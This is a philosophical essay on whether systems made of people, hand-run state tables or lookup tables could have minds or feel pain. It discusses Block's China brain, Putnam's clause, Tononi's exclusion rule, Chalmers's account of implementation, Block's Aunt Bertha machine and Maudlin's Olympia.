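Few people would object to ruling out pain in a swarm, but the clause matters more for systems whose parts are people and whose behaviour is like a person's. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Dneprov, had already described a simple system of people working as a machine. In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), 1,400 young mathematicians spend a Sunday in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The narrator has to pass on only the first four digits of each number, so when his neighbour says 111010, he says 1110 to the girl in front of him. Eventually she gets fed up and leaves, and he gives his numbers to the man on her left instead.

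The next day, Professor Zarubin tells the delegates that they acted as a computer called the Ural and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. Their translation was "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator suspects that the girl's departure caused the mistake.

Zarubin argues that if people could do this without knowing what they were doing, a machine made of valves and magnets doesn't think either. Golovin, a delegate, objects that the people had been acting like neurons, and that many neurons together produce a thought. Zarubin replies that in that case the air must have been full of "superthoughts" unknown to the people producing them.

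He gave up too easily. Zarubin's reply only makes the idea sound silly, and the delegates' ignorance is no better evidence than the ignorance of Searle's operator. Zarubin also assumes that if people can't form a thinking machine, valves can't either. Someone who accepts a rule like Putnam's could say that the stadium failed to think because its parts were conscious mathematicians, in which case the experiment proves nothing about valves.

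Lawrence Davis applied the idea to pain in a 1974 talk at MIT, which Dennett later described and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He imagined using telephone lines and offices full of people to implement a functionalist theory of pain, perhaps inside a giant robot. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff do the right work, even if they are thinking only about their jobs.

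Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a robot that looks like you from the outside. Inside its hollow head, nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons connects to the nerves that control movement. Little men inside each carry out one square of a table that describes you. One of them acts only when card G is posted and light 17 is on, so he rarely has anything to do. None of the men needs much intelligence, yet the robot behaves as you would.

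In another version, Block supposes that China's government has been converted to functionalism and that each citizen takes over one little man's square. Satellites replace the card on the wall so that everyone in the country can see the current state. Block sees no problem with the radio link between this external brain and its artificial body. He imagines that clinics might one day remove people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio, so that customers could still move about.

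Many retellings, including the encyclopedia's, instead have each citizen act as a neuron, with a list of people to telephone. Block mentions a neuron-by-neuron version only in a note, where he says intuition "seems to founder" on it. He is more confident about the state-table version, where he thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether the system feels anything.

### Which parts does the clause exclude?

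Under Putnam's clause, the robot can't feel pain because the little men can, which seems to give functionalists an easy way to agree with Block. The same reasoning would rule out a mind produced by an operator with paper. But Block points out that the clause doesn't make clear how many of the parts must have the relevant organisation, and he finds no satisfactory way to specify this.

If the clause excludes only systems in which every part has that organisation, it doesn't exclude the robot or an operator with a billion slips, because the slips and some parts of the robot's mechanical body feel nothing. If one part with that organisation is enough, the clause excludes both, along with pregnant women and people with sentient parasites.

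Block therefore considers a version that excludes a system only if such parts play a "crucial role" in giving the whole its organisation. Under this version, a pregnant woman can still feel pain, because the fetus doesn't do her thinking. The table shows what each version implies. Its last row covers an example that Block uses against the "crucial role" version.

| System | All parts must have the organisation | One part is enough | One part with a crucial role is enough |
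|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of sentient bees | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Pregnant woman | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Robot run by little men | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Operator with slips | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Person made of tiny spaceships | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |

A further problem arises if the operator memorises the whole table and the system now running in his head has the organisation required for pain. If having one such part is enough to rule out pain in the whole, then he can't feel pain for as long as he remembers the rules, even if he drops a brick on his foot. The "crucial role" version avoids this, because his own organisation doesn't depend on the memorised system. But memorising the table makes it unclear whether he is part of the system or the system is part of him. In Chalmers's series of cases, the records still affect one another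 in the same way after they are moved from the skull into the demon's memory, so it would be odd if the move determined whether they produced pain.

### People the size of electrons

The person in the last row lives in a distant part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. Some of the people there are much smaller than our elementary particles. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it, building spaceships the size of electrons and protons and flying them just as those particles would move. The ships also generate the radiation the particles give off. In this way, the tiny people make large quantities of something that behaves like oxygen, carbon and other elements.

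You arrive without knowing any of this and start a colony. You grow crops in the new matter and breathe it, and since your body constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, after a few years you consist mainly of spaceships. Their crews have the organisation of sentient beings, and they are crucial to your own organisation because your atoms would fall apart without them. Block thinks you would be just as capable of feeling pain as before, since the electrochemistry of your synapses is the same and, as far as anyone knows, changes that don't affect it don't affect the mind.

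Block also suggests imagining that your spouse has consisted of this matter since birth, because your parents-in-law went on the expedition. This answers the suspicion that the example might work only because it is about you and the change is gradual. He also considers giving the crews the same aim as the little men in the robot, to copy your functional organisation, and thinks this makes little difference to our intuitions. Putnam could add a condition to distinguish the crews from the little men, but Block says this would be entirely ad hoc.

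Block also gives a less fanciful example. Surgeons sometimes cut the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain to stop epilepsy from spreading, and studies of these patients suggest that each half has the organisation of a sentient being. People who have lost one hemisphere also remain sentient. If each of your hemispheres has that organisation, Putnam's clause implies that you can't feel pain, but that you could if a surgeon removed one of them. A defender could reply that a hemisphere doesn't have that organisation *separately*, because it depends on connections to the other half. Block anticipates this and accepts that the hemispheres have many extra connections, but he imagines Martians with many more inputs and outputs than we have, so that half a human brain could be organised like a whole Martian one.

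If having conscious parts isn't the problem, something else must explain the doubt about the robot. Block concludes that it is how the parts' minds contribute to the working of the whole, not how much goes on in them. The little men get bored and excited, but the crews' minds may be just as busy, and you would still feel pain. The crews affect what your particles are, but they make no difference to your psychology or neurology, and no test in either science would reveal them. The robot, by contrast, can match your behaviour without having either your psychology or your neurology.

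An operator with a slip for each neuron falls somewhere between these cases. His boredom, like a pilot's, can affect the system only through the mark he writes, and above that level the slips are organised like a brain, though they aren't neurons. Block thinks our doubts partly reflect a reasonable view that our minds depend on our particular psychology or neurophysiology. That view gives a reason to doubt that the slips produce a mind, but the same reason would apply if levers moved them, so it doesn't depend on the operator being conscious.

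### If your neurons were conscious

A person inside such a system may find it hard to believe that the system has a mind. Cole (1984), in *Thought and thought experiments*, imagined himself as the system instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he supposed that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what was happening to it, such as being drenched in chemicals by its neighbours and squirting chemicals at others. The neurons, which might think only in Chinese, would find it implausible that all this produced another consciousness, let alone one that understood English. They would be wrong, because Cole would be conscious and would understand English but no Chinese. He infers that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of the parts that implement a system.

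This answers Zarubin well, since he treats the delegates' ignorance as decisive. It works less well against Putnam, who could deny that Cole would be conscious if his neurons had the relevant organisation. The neurons would then be right that their work produced no mind besides their own.

Block considers a similar challenge to his own doubts. Suppose an X-ray shows that your head contains thousands of trained fleas, each responsible for one square of your state table. If you know for certain that you are conscious, whatever is in your head, then at least one system run by fleas is conscious. Block replies that this is like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. He argues that someone who doubts that flea-run heads have experiences should equally doubt that his own head is full of fleas.

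The reply works for the fleas, but anyone who accepts Putnam's clause has to be confident that no crucial part of their own brain has the relevant organisation. This is easy enough to believe of individual neurons. But if neurologists found good evidence that some circuit in every healthy brain had simple pains of its own, it would be more sensible to reject the clause than to conclude that nobody had ever felt pain.

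### Ant colonies and countries

To make a group mind seem natural, Schwitzgebel imagines animals on a planet around the star Antares that look like woolly mammoths but have ten million tiny insects where their brains should be. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, and their interactions control the animal. These "antheads" think about ten times more slowly than we do, but they visit Earth, learn our languages, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare, though no individual insect knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists, who hold that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised, should accept that the antheads are conscious too, because denying it would favour beings built like us.

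He then argues that a materialist should probably say the same about the United States, considered as a large, spread-out thing with people among its parts. It responds to threats, looks for asteroids, and keeps track of itself by means of a census. He also compares the amount of information it exchanges with the amount in a brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each. There are about 3 × 10⁸ Americans, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, then

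(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ = 10¹¹ × 10³

The two totals match, but this isn't strong evidence because the fraction is a guess. Schwitzgebel says quantity isn't enough, since a huge computer download wouldn't be conscious. His argument depends on whether the country is organised well enough to be conscious, and one can doubt that while accepting that the antheads are conscious.

Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a country's impressive abilities may come mostly from its citizens' own abilities and only slightly from how the citizens are connected. An extreme case would be a mammoth controlled by two little people who sit in its hump and talk to each other. It is easy to believe that the two people are conscious and the mammoth isn't. An operator who doesn't understand the table is much more like an ant than one of these people. His intelligence helps him find the right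 rule, but the content of the encoded mind's conversation comes from the table and the records.

François Kammerer turned this thought into a more careful rule about nested minds. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, considers a whole whose organisation would normally be enough for some conscious state. The whole lacks that state, he says, if one of its parts has a role that meets two conditions:

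- The part can perform the role only if it has conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do.
- If no part performed a role of this kind, the whole would lose the organisation needed for the conscious state.

Under this rule, the United States isn't conscious, because it couldn't act as it does unless its citizens thought about it. The antheads can be conscious, since no ant needs to think about the anthead it belongs to. A person whose neurons have been replaced by tiny organisms can also be conscious, even if the organisms know what they are doing, because ordinary neurons could do the same job without knowing anything.

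Kammerer doesn't discuss an operator with a state table, but his rule clearly allows one. The operator needs to think about marks, not about the encoded mind, and levers could do his job. Even if he learns what the table describes, he doesn't need that knowledge to update a slip. The rule would exclude someone who was told to "reply as this woman would" and had to work out what she would say, because his thoughts about her would produce the answers, much as an actor's do.

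Whoever wrote the table presumably thought about the mind it encodes. But Kammerer says that a brain operation can change how someone's brain is organised without becoming part of that organisation. By the same reasoning, an author who has finished writing the table isn't part of the system that runs it.

In his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel imagines a man called Leo who processes video from an undersea trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group is conscious. On Tuesday he finds out but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to lose part of its sight. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that thought to keep working. The video looks the same on all four days. Yet if Leo's thought about the group is "required" on Wednesday, the group goes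 blind to the trench for that day without noticing.

An operator who kept updating slips only out of concern for the encoded mind would be in Leo's position. Kammerer could answer with his second condition, since someone who knew nothing about the group could process the video just as well. But Schwitzgebel applies such a strict standard to the United States. We could imagine replacing its citizens with unconscious beings that behaved identically, so perhaps no citizen's conscious thoughts are strictly required either. Kammerer needs a standard that excludes the country without excluding the group on Leo's bad day, and it isn't obvious what that standard would be.

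Kammerer defends his rule by comparing a country with a puppet. We don't think a puppet is conscious, he argues, because the puppeteer's mind explains what it does, and we shouldn't assume more minds than we need to explain behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that we could also explain a person's behaviour by describing her cells, and that an army's goals often explain its movements more simply than each private's motives do. The puppet comparison is also weak for the hand-run system, because the operator's thoughts explain why each mark follows the rules but not why the marks add up to a sensible conversation.

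### Integrated information and exclusion

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is less favourable to the operator. According to this much-disputed theory, consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, and a number called Φ (phi) measures how much it integrates. Roughly, Φ is high when a system's parts affect one another so much that dividing it would destroy much of what it does as a whole. The theory implies that even a photodiode, a simple light detector, can have a tiny amount of consciousness.

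Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection*, describes how Tononi's view of nested minds changed. In his work from 2004 to 2009, Tononi denied a separate consciousness to any part of a larger, more tightly integrated system, but allowed a highly integrated part to be conscious inside a less integrated whole that was also conscious. He later ruled this out by adopting an exclusion rule under which, if systems X and Y overlap and Φ(X) is greater than Φ(Y), Y isn't conscious. In the discussion of Schwitzgebel's post, a reader quotes passages in which Tononi applies the rule to systems of different sizes and to systems that work at different speeds.

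To apply this to an operator with paper, let O be the highly integrated part of his brain that makes him conscious when he isn't working. Let H be the hand-run system, which includes O, the slips and the table. If nothing else that overlaps with them has a higher Φ, there are three possibilities:

| Comparison | Operator | Hand-run system |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(O) > Φ(H) | Conscious | Not conscious |
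| Φ(H) > Φ(O) | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Φ(O) = Φ(H) | The rule doesn't decide | The rule doesn't decide |

So the operator and the whole system can't both be conscious if one has a higher Φ than the other. The operator seems very likely to have the higher Φ. Huge numbers of neurons in his brain affect one another within milliseconds, while his brain and the paper affect each other only through the few marks he reads and the one he writes. Cutting him off from the paper would destroy little of what goes on in his brain. This is an estimate rather than a calculation, but if it is right, the operator remains conscious and H doesn't have a mind.

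The slips alone don't overlap with O, so the rule doesn't prevent them from being conscious. But they affect one another only through the operator, so without him they integrate nothing.

If levers replaced the operator, there would be no conscious brain for the system to compete with. The levers and slips might then be conscious if they were integrated enough. On this theory, unlike Chalmers's, replacing a person with levers could change whether the system is conscious even if every mark stayed the same. Whether the operator was bored or knew what the table described would matter only if it changed how well integrated his brain was.

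Suppose, however, that after years of practice he updates slips automatically, using circuits outside O, while he thinks about something else. The slips and those circuits would then form a system that didn't overlap with his conscious mind, so the rule would allow both to be conscious. Learning to do the job without paying attention could remove an obstacle to the encoded mind, even though what he writes would be the same.

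Tononi defends exclusion by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need. He adds that it seems absurd for a third consciousness to arise when two people talk. In a note that another reader of the post quoted, he also suggested that exclusion may better fit our sense that each of us has a single consciousness with sharp boundaries.

Schwitzgebel finds these reasons weak. Someone who attributes consciousness to a photodiode already accepts something most people find absurd, so they can't easily dismiss a faint group consciousness for sounding strange. Occam's razor doesn't settle the matter either, because it isn't clear when a whole counts as an extra thing. For example, nobody rejects a hydrogen atom as unnecessary on the grounds that we already believe in its proton and electron.

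He also thinks that exclusion has strange consequences of its own. If an election had enough voters and ballot measures, and combined their choices in the right way, its Φ might exceed that of any voter's brain. Every voter would then lose consciousness while continuing to behave normally. Because the threshold is sharp, a single postal vote could make the difference. Similarly, a slightly faster way of reading the slips might raise Φ(H) just above Φ(O), and the operator would go on writing marks and talking as usual without feeling anything.

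This is the sudden break that Chalmers finds implausible in the fading argument. A defender of exclusion can accept it, because the theory explains why the break occurs where it does, namely that one Φ overtakes another. But it is still hard to believe that one more ballot could end a person's whole experience without changing his brain.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed that exclusion applies only within a single level of organisation. A conscious crowd could then have people as its units without affecting their minds. Schwitzgebel objected that this would also allow a third consciousness to arise from two people talking, which Tononi wanted to rule out. After rereading Tononi's wording, the reader agreed that exclusion applies across different scales.

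One can also accept the rest of the theory without the exclusion rule. Tononi's note describes an alternative, "superposition", on which every set of elements with a Φ above zero is conscious, even if the sets overlap. An operator and his slips would then have some joint consciousness in addition to his own. But it might be very faint, and it would not have to resemble the experience of the person the table describes. Two people deciding where to have lunch would have a joint consciousness for the same reason, without following any table.

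## Does it matter that the mind is written as a table?

An operator could give people outside the room the same replies using two very different sets of papers. In many-slip execution, each neuron of the encoded brain has its own slip, and the operator updates every slip from its neighbours. In single-card execution, one card names the state of the whole brain, and he swaps it for another at each step. But Chalmers's argument, in which slips gradually replace neurons, applies only to many-slip execution. Whether there is a mind in the room might therefore depend on which papers the operator uses, even if it doesn't depend on what he thinks.

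### One card or 86 billion slips

Three slips, P, Q and R, are enough to show the difference. Each slip takes the old mark of the one before it, and P takes R's. In the single-card version, eight cards named after trees stand for the eight possible patterns of marks.

| P, Q, R now | P, Q, R next | Card now | Card next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Ash | Birch |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Birch | Cedar |
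| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Cedar | Ash |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Elm | Fir |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Fir | Holly |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Holly | Elm |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Oak | Oak |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Pine | Pine |

If the slips start at 1, 0, 0, the operator goes through the patterns in the first three rows again and again. With cards, he goes from Ash to Birch to Cedar and back to Ash. Suppose somebody changes Q from 0 to 1 just before the first step. After the step, R reads 1 instead of 0, while P and Q read what they would have read anyway, so one can trace an effect from Q to R. The Ash card has no part that stands for Q. To make the same change, somebody has to replace Ash with Elm, and the operator then puts up Fir instead of Birch.

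Writing "100" on the card instead of "Ash" wouldn't help as long as the operator looked up the whole label at once. If he noticed the pattern and began working out each digit from the one beside it, the card would then work as a row of slips.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Real neurons aren't simple switches, but suppose that each were either on or off at every step. Many-slip execution would then need 86 billion slips, and if each neuron's rule listed a thousand neighbours, the rule book would have about 86 trillion entries. A single card would have to name one of

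2^86,000,000,000 ≈ 10^26,000,000,000

possible states. The name alone would run to about 26 billion digits, which at 3,000 digits a page would fill more than eight million pages. The table would need at least one row for every state.

The operator would read hardly any of those rows. At a thousand steps per second of the encoded life, eighty years take about 2.5 trillion steps, so he would read at most 2.5 trillion rows. Nearly all the information about how the neurons affect one another would be in the rows he never reads. In the small example, an operator who reads the Ash row finds only the word "Birch". To discover that R depends on Q, he would have to compare it with the Elm row, which he never reads. An operator with slips uses the rule connecting Q to R at every step. A defender of the encoded mind can therefore appeal to the causal interactions among the slips, but single-card execution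 has no such interactions.

### A rock that runs every program

It may seem fussy to care about more than the sequence of states. Putnam showed what happens if one doesn't. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he turned against the functionalism he had introduced and offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite state table, and an open system is anything exposed to outside influences, such as a rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof before attacking it:

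1. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice.
2. Somebody watches the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. They call the conditions it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. They choose a state table, such as one for a machine that alternates between A and B. In seven steps, this machine goes ABABABA.
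4. They let a mean "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b mean "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes abababa, just as the table requires.

The method also works for any other sequence, including seven successive states of an encoded brain that receives no input. It resembles Block's bucket-of-water example, but Putnam also argued that each of the rock's states causes the next.

Shagrir reports a similar claim by Searle, that the wall behind him implements the word-processing program WordStar. Schweizer (2012) explains in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes* that Searle wanted to show that computation isn't intrinsic to physical systems and that observers project it onto them to suit their interests. If Searle is right, whether a pile of slips carries out a brain's table depends on how somebody interprets it. A toothache doesn't seem to depend on interpretation, so carrying out a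 table couldn't produce one.

### What Chalmers requires

Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam can derive the rock's condition in the next minute only by using facts about what will happen to it during that minute, and Chalmers calls this illegitimate. Like the bucket, the rock has nothing corresponding to the parts of a table that aren't used.

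These defects are easy to repair. Chalmers adds a clock, which goes through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's states stand for the states in the actual run when the dial is at 1, and for a run that starts from a state the first run missed when it is at 2. Further settings cover any states still missing. A rock with a clock and a dial therefore implements every table that has no inputs. Chalmers accepts this because he thinks such tables are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, as in a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

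Adding inputs solves only part of the problem. If an operator drops every incoming slip into a tray, each possible history of inputs leaves the room in a different physical condition, and we can label these conditions to fit any table that would give the same outputs. Chalmers compares a machine that answers 0 to every number with one that works out whether each number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. With a tray and a dial, an operator who writes 0 every time without thinking would also count as running the prime-testing table. Chalmers finds this very counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it as long as a state is a single item without parts.

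His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states are lists of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. The table gives a rule for each component's next value. The components might be neurons, or the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A physical system implements the automaton only if it meets two requirements:

- **Correct transitions on unused inputs.** For every combination of component states and inputs, including those that never occur, the system would go into the combination that the table specifies.
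- **Separate parts.** Each component has its own physical region, and the regions can vary independently.

An operator with a single card and a complete table meets the requirement about unused inputs, since he would look up the right row for any card and any slip. But nothing on his desk corresponds to Q or to any particular neuron, so he implements only an automaton with undivided states. An operator with 86 billion slips, one for each neuron, meets both requirements. Chalmers points out that for every combinatorial-state automaton with finitely many components, there is one with undivided states that can simulate it, so the two operators' replies need never differ.

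This doesn't prove that the card fails to bring about a mind. Chalmers's principle is that anything organised like a conscious brain is conscious, which leaves open whether other things are conscious too. But someone who thinks single-card execution produces a mind will need a different argument.

The requirements may also be too permissive. Shagrir discusses systems that implement more than one automaton at the same time and so might have more than one mind. The same slips might then be part of two different minds. This would be strange, but much less damaging than if a rock implemented every automaton.

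### Is hand execution a counterexample?

Schweizer thinks Chalmers is too strict in requiring that each state of an implementation cause the next. His counterexample is a person who works through a Turing machine's table with a pencil, drawing the tape at each step. No drawing causes the next one, which appears because the person understands the rules and chooses to follow them. Yet Schweizer regards this as a model case of implementing a Turing machine.

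Fodor started from much the same observation and concluded that the operator doesn't implement the program. The reply to Fodor works here too, because the person would have drawn something else if the earlier drawing had been different.

Schweizer then supposes that Searle tosses a coin before every step, follows the rule only if it lands heads, and gets heads every time. Over twenty steps, the chance of this is about one in a million. Schweizer says that Searle has still implemented the program, although no law of nature made the right sequence predictable. He may be right, but the coin determines only whether Searle applies the rule, not which mark he writes when he does. If Searle had scribbled at random and happened to produce the right marks, it would be much less natural to say that he had carried out the program.

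Another of Schweizer's examples is a pocket calculator that accepts numbers of up to six digits. It can't add a million to a million, but we still say that it adds. He infers that our purposes determine how many unused inputs a system must be able to handle, and that a single run on a single input is just the extreme case. But addition has infinitely many cases, while a table for finitely many on/off neurons with finitely many inputs has a finite number, so a careful operator could in principle be ready for all of them. The calculator example shows that a physical device can't be ready for infinitely many inputs, but this is no reason to think that being ready for one is enough.

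### Aunt Bertha's conversations

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that doesn't need a brain's table. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite. To make the remarks convincing, the programmers answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would if her nephew asked her to answer silly questions on a teletype. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

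A neater version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each possible remark and a new branch for everything the judge might say next. An operator could run it from an enormous book. Each page would list the possible remarks, each with a reply and a page number. He would copy out the reply, turn to the page given and wait for the next remark.

The machine answers the judge sensibly, and would have done so whatever the judge had asked. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He admits he can't say exactly what "richness" the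 machine's processing lacks, but thinks a clear counterexample doesn't require this.

Block also considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

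His verdict doesn't necessarily apply to a single card that names brain states. The conversation book records only what people have typed. A brain's table also has different rows for an Aunt Bertha who is silently thinking about lunch and one who isn't, even if both would type the same reply. On the card, however, these differences appear only as different names, and Chalmers would say that names aren't enough.

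Block doesn't think simulating neurons is enough either. His other examples of devices that are arguably not intelligent include a computer that works out the changing states of all a person's neurons, which is close to many-slip execution. He says a similar device, which works out the paths of all the particles in a philosopher's body, isn't doing philosophy but calculating trajectories in order to mimic someone who is. This may describe the calculation correctly, but particles also follow trajectories in the philosopher's own head, so it doesn't rule out that some philosophy is going on as well.

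### How to turn a mind into a table

Almost everyone who hears about Block's machine agrees with him, according to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, who thinks that they haven't considered what the table would have to be like. He first estimates its size. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time and has 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible remarks. Restricting the judge mainly to common words reduces this to roughly 10³⁶⁷. With fifty exchanges, the tree has

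(10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10^18,350

places in it. (McDermott gives the figure as about 10^17,500.) Recording which of these places the conversation has reached takes only about 61,000 binary digits, or less than eight kilobytes. Written in ordinary digits, the operator's card would fill about six pages. The cost lies in finding the next card, since the table that connects them wouldn't fit in the known universe.

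McDermott argues that a tree-shaped table doesn't show that a machine is trivial. The tree specifies which state follows which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next. A computer that runs for only an hour has a finite number of possible histories, and if it stores what people tell it, it will almost certainly never return to an earlier state. A genuine working model of Aunt Bertha's mind would therefore have a tree-shaped table, and so would a room with 86 billion slips.

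For the machine that really does look up every reply, McDermott relies on loop unrolling, a technique that makes programs run faster. If a program repeatedly does A and then checks whether to stop, a programmer can write out A three times between checks. The program becomes longer but does the same thing. The model of Aunt Bertha also has a loop, in which it reads a remark, reacts to it and updates its memory. McDermott unrolls this loop for the whole hour and continues transforming the program until it is only a vast tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, answer that". He finds no plausible point in the series at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the model has beliefs and desires, we should grant them to the table too. He leaves experience out of his argument and allows that the model itself might lack it.

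Chalmers doubted that small steps could lead from a brain to a giant table without changing its behaviour. McDermott's steps start from a computer program and preserve its behaviour for an hour, but they change how it is organised. Suppose the judge asks for the sum of 347 and 702. The original program adds the numbers, whereas the table has "1049" written beside the question. Somebody or something had to work out that answer in advance, along with a reply to everything else the judge might say.

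McDermott doesn't allow programmers to make the table by acting out every conversation, because the machine would then only be passing on their thoughts after a delay. He thinks his own method avoids this problem because the rules for transforming the program are mindless. But it is hard to see how anyone could fill in the replies without working through what the model would do in each conversation. If running the model produces thoughts, the finished table may only be passing on those thoughts after a delay.

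McDermott's argument about the operator is stronger. We think that someone who looks up square roots in a printed table doesn't understand square roots, and McDermott says misplaced anthropomorphism tempts us to say the same about the machine. He finds the same mistake in Searle's Chinese room argument.

### Olympia

The requirement about unused inputs means that whether an operator implements a table today can depend on rules he won't need today. If experience comes from implementing the right table, it seems that a page nobody opens could determine whether a toothache is felt. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) turned this into an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be true. He assumes that suitable requirements about unused inputs can block Putnam's proof, and then attacks what those requirements imply about experience. His argument doesn't rely on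 anything like Putnam's proof, as the abstract of *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out.

He considers three claims:

- **Sufficiency.** Any machine that runs a certain program from a certain starting point has a certain experience while it does so.
- **Necessity.** Nothing has this experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience.** If two systems undergo exactly the same physical activity during a period, they have the same experience during it. An inert object that has no causal connection with a system therefore can't affect what it experiences.

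To show that the three are inconsistent, Maudlin designs the laziest machine that could run the program:

1. He begins with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs it in the ordinary way. Her tape is a series of water troughs, each of which represents 1 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. She checks, fills and drains them.
2. He notes which troughs she visits during one particular run and lines them up in that order. If she returns to a trough, he puts a second one further along and connects the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level.
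3. He replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row once. It carries a hose to fill troughs and strikes rods that open drains. He sets up the rods and some barriers beforehand so that the arm makes the same changes as Klara did. It does this without responding to what is in the troughs.
4. He attaches a float to each trough and latches it at the water level that the arm should find there. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the level is right, the float stays still, and otherwise it rises or falls.
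5. Beside each trough he puts a copy of Klara, stopped in the state she would have reached by then. A block of wood jams her gears, and a chain connects it to the float. If the float moves, it frees this Klara to take over, and the arm stops.

Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. On the original run, no float moves and no Klara turns a gear. But if any trough had been different, a Klara would have started up and done what the program required. Olympia therefore runs the program and, by sufficiency, has the experience. If the chains are removed, the arm fills and drains the same troughs as before, but it is only repeating a fixed routine, so by necessity there is no experience. Yet the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by supervenience the experience must be the same.

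Maudlin says that, for all he knows, water troughs and hoses could have toothaches, and he finds it no easier to understand how neurons can. He therefore doesn't rely on the idea of plumbing with feelings seeming ridiculous. He also rejects Searle's argument, saying that if somebody ran a toothache program by hand, we shouldn't expect the operator's own tooth to hurt.

A person could do the arm's job. Suppose a clerk copies every mark from a script of an honest operator's run, without working anything out. Colleagues who know the rules are asleep in the next room, and an alarm will wake one of them if any slip differs from what the script assumes. No slip does, so they sleep all day. The clerk and his colleagues together would have handled any marks correctly, but the clerk alone is no better than the cheat with the crib sheet. If the mind depends on that difference, sending the sleeping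 colleagues home could end somebody's toothache, which seems absurd.

### Can idle machinery make a difference?

In a note, Chalmers says that the argument deserves an in-depth treatment, but insists that what a system would do is part of its computational organisation. Anyone who takes this view has to deny Maudlin's form of supervenience and say that the sleeping colleagues do matter. They could claim that the physical process is different when the colleagues are there, because their presence changes what would have happened under other conditions.

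Maudlin thinks this stretches the idea of a process too far. He gives the example of a pinball machine in which a ball launched from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. A bumper in a corner that the ball doesn't reach on one shot would affect other shots, but it is hard to see how the bumper changes what happens on that one.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. This distinction suggests a way to answer Maudlin. An algorithm covers every input, but a computation happens on one occasion, so we can ask what the clerk actually does as well as what would have happened with other slips.

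| Who writes the marks | Works out each mark from the others | Would handle other marks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest operator | Yes | Yes |
| Honest operator, unused rules torn out | Yes | No |
| Clerk with a script | No | No |
| Clerk with a script and sleeping colleagues | No | Yes |

Someone who thinks that experience depends on parts actually affecting one another can say that the clerk produces no toothache, with or without his colleagues, and that Olympia has none, with or without her chains. On this view, the honest operator could produce one, and it would continue if somebody removed the rules he wasn't going to need. This keeps supervenience but gives up sufficiency as Maudlin states it, since running the program no longer guarantees the experience. Maudlin would say that this abandons the computational theory, because a state table doesn't specify how parts affect one another.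 But Chalmers already requires separate parts as well as a table, and it is natural to add that those parts must really affect one another on the occasion in question.

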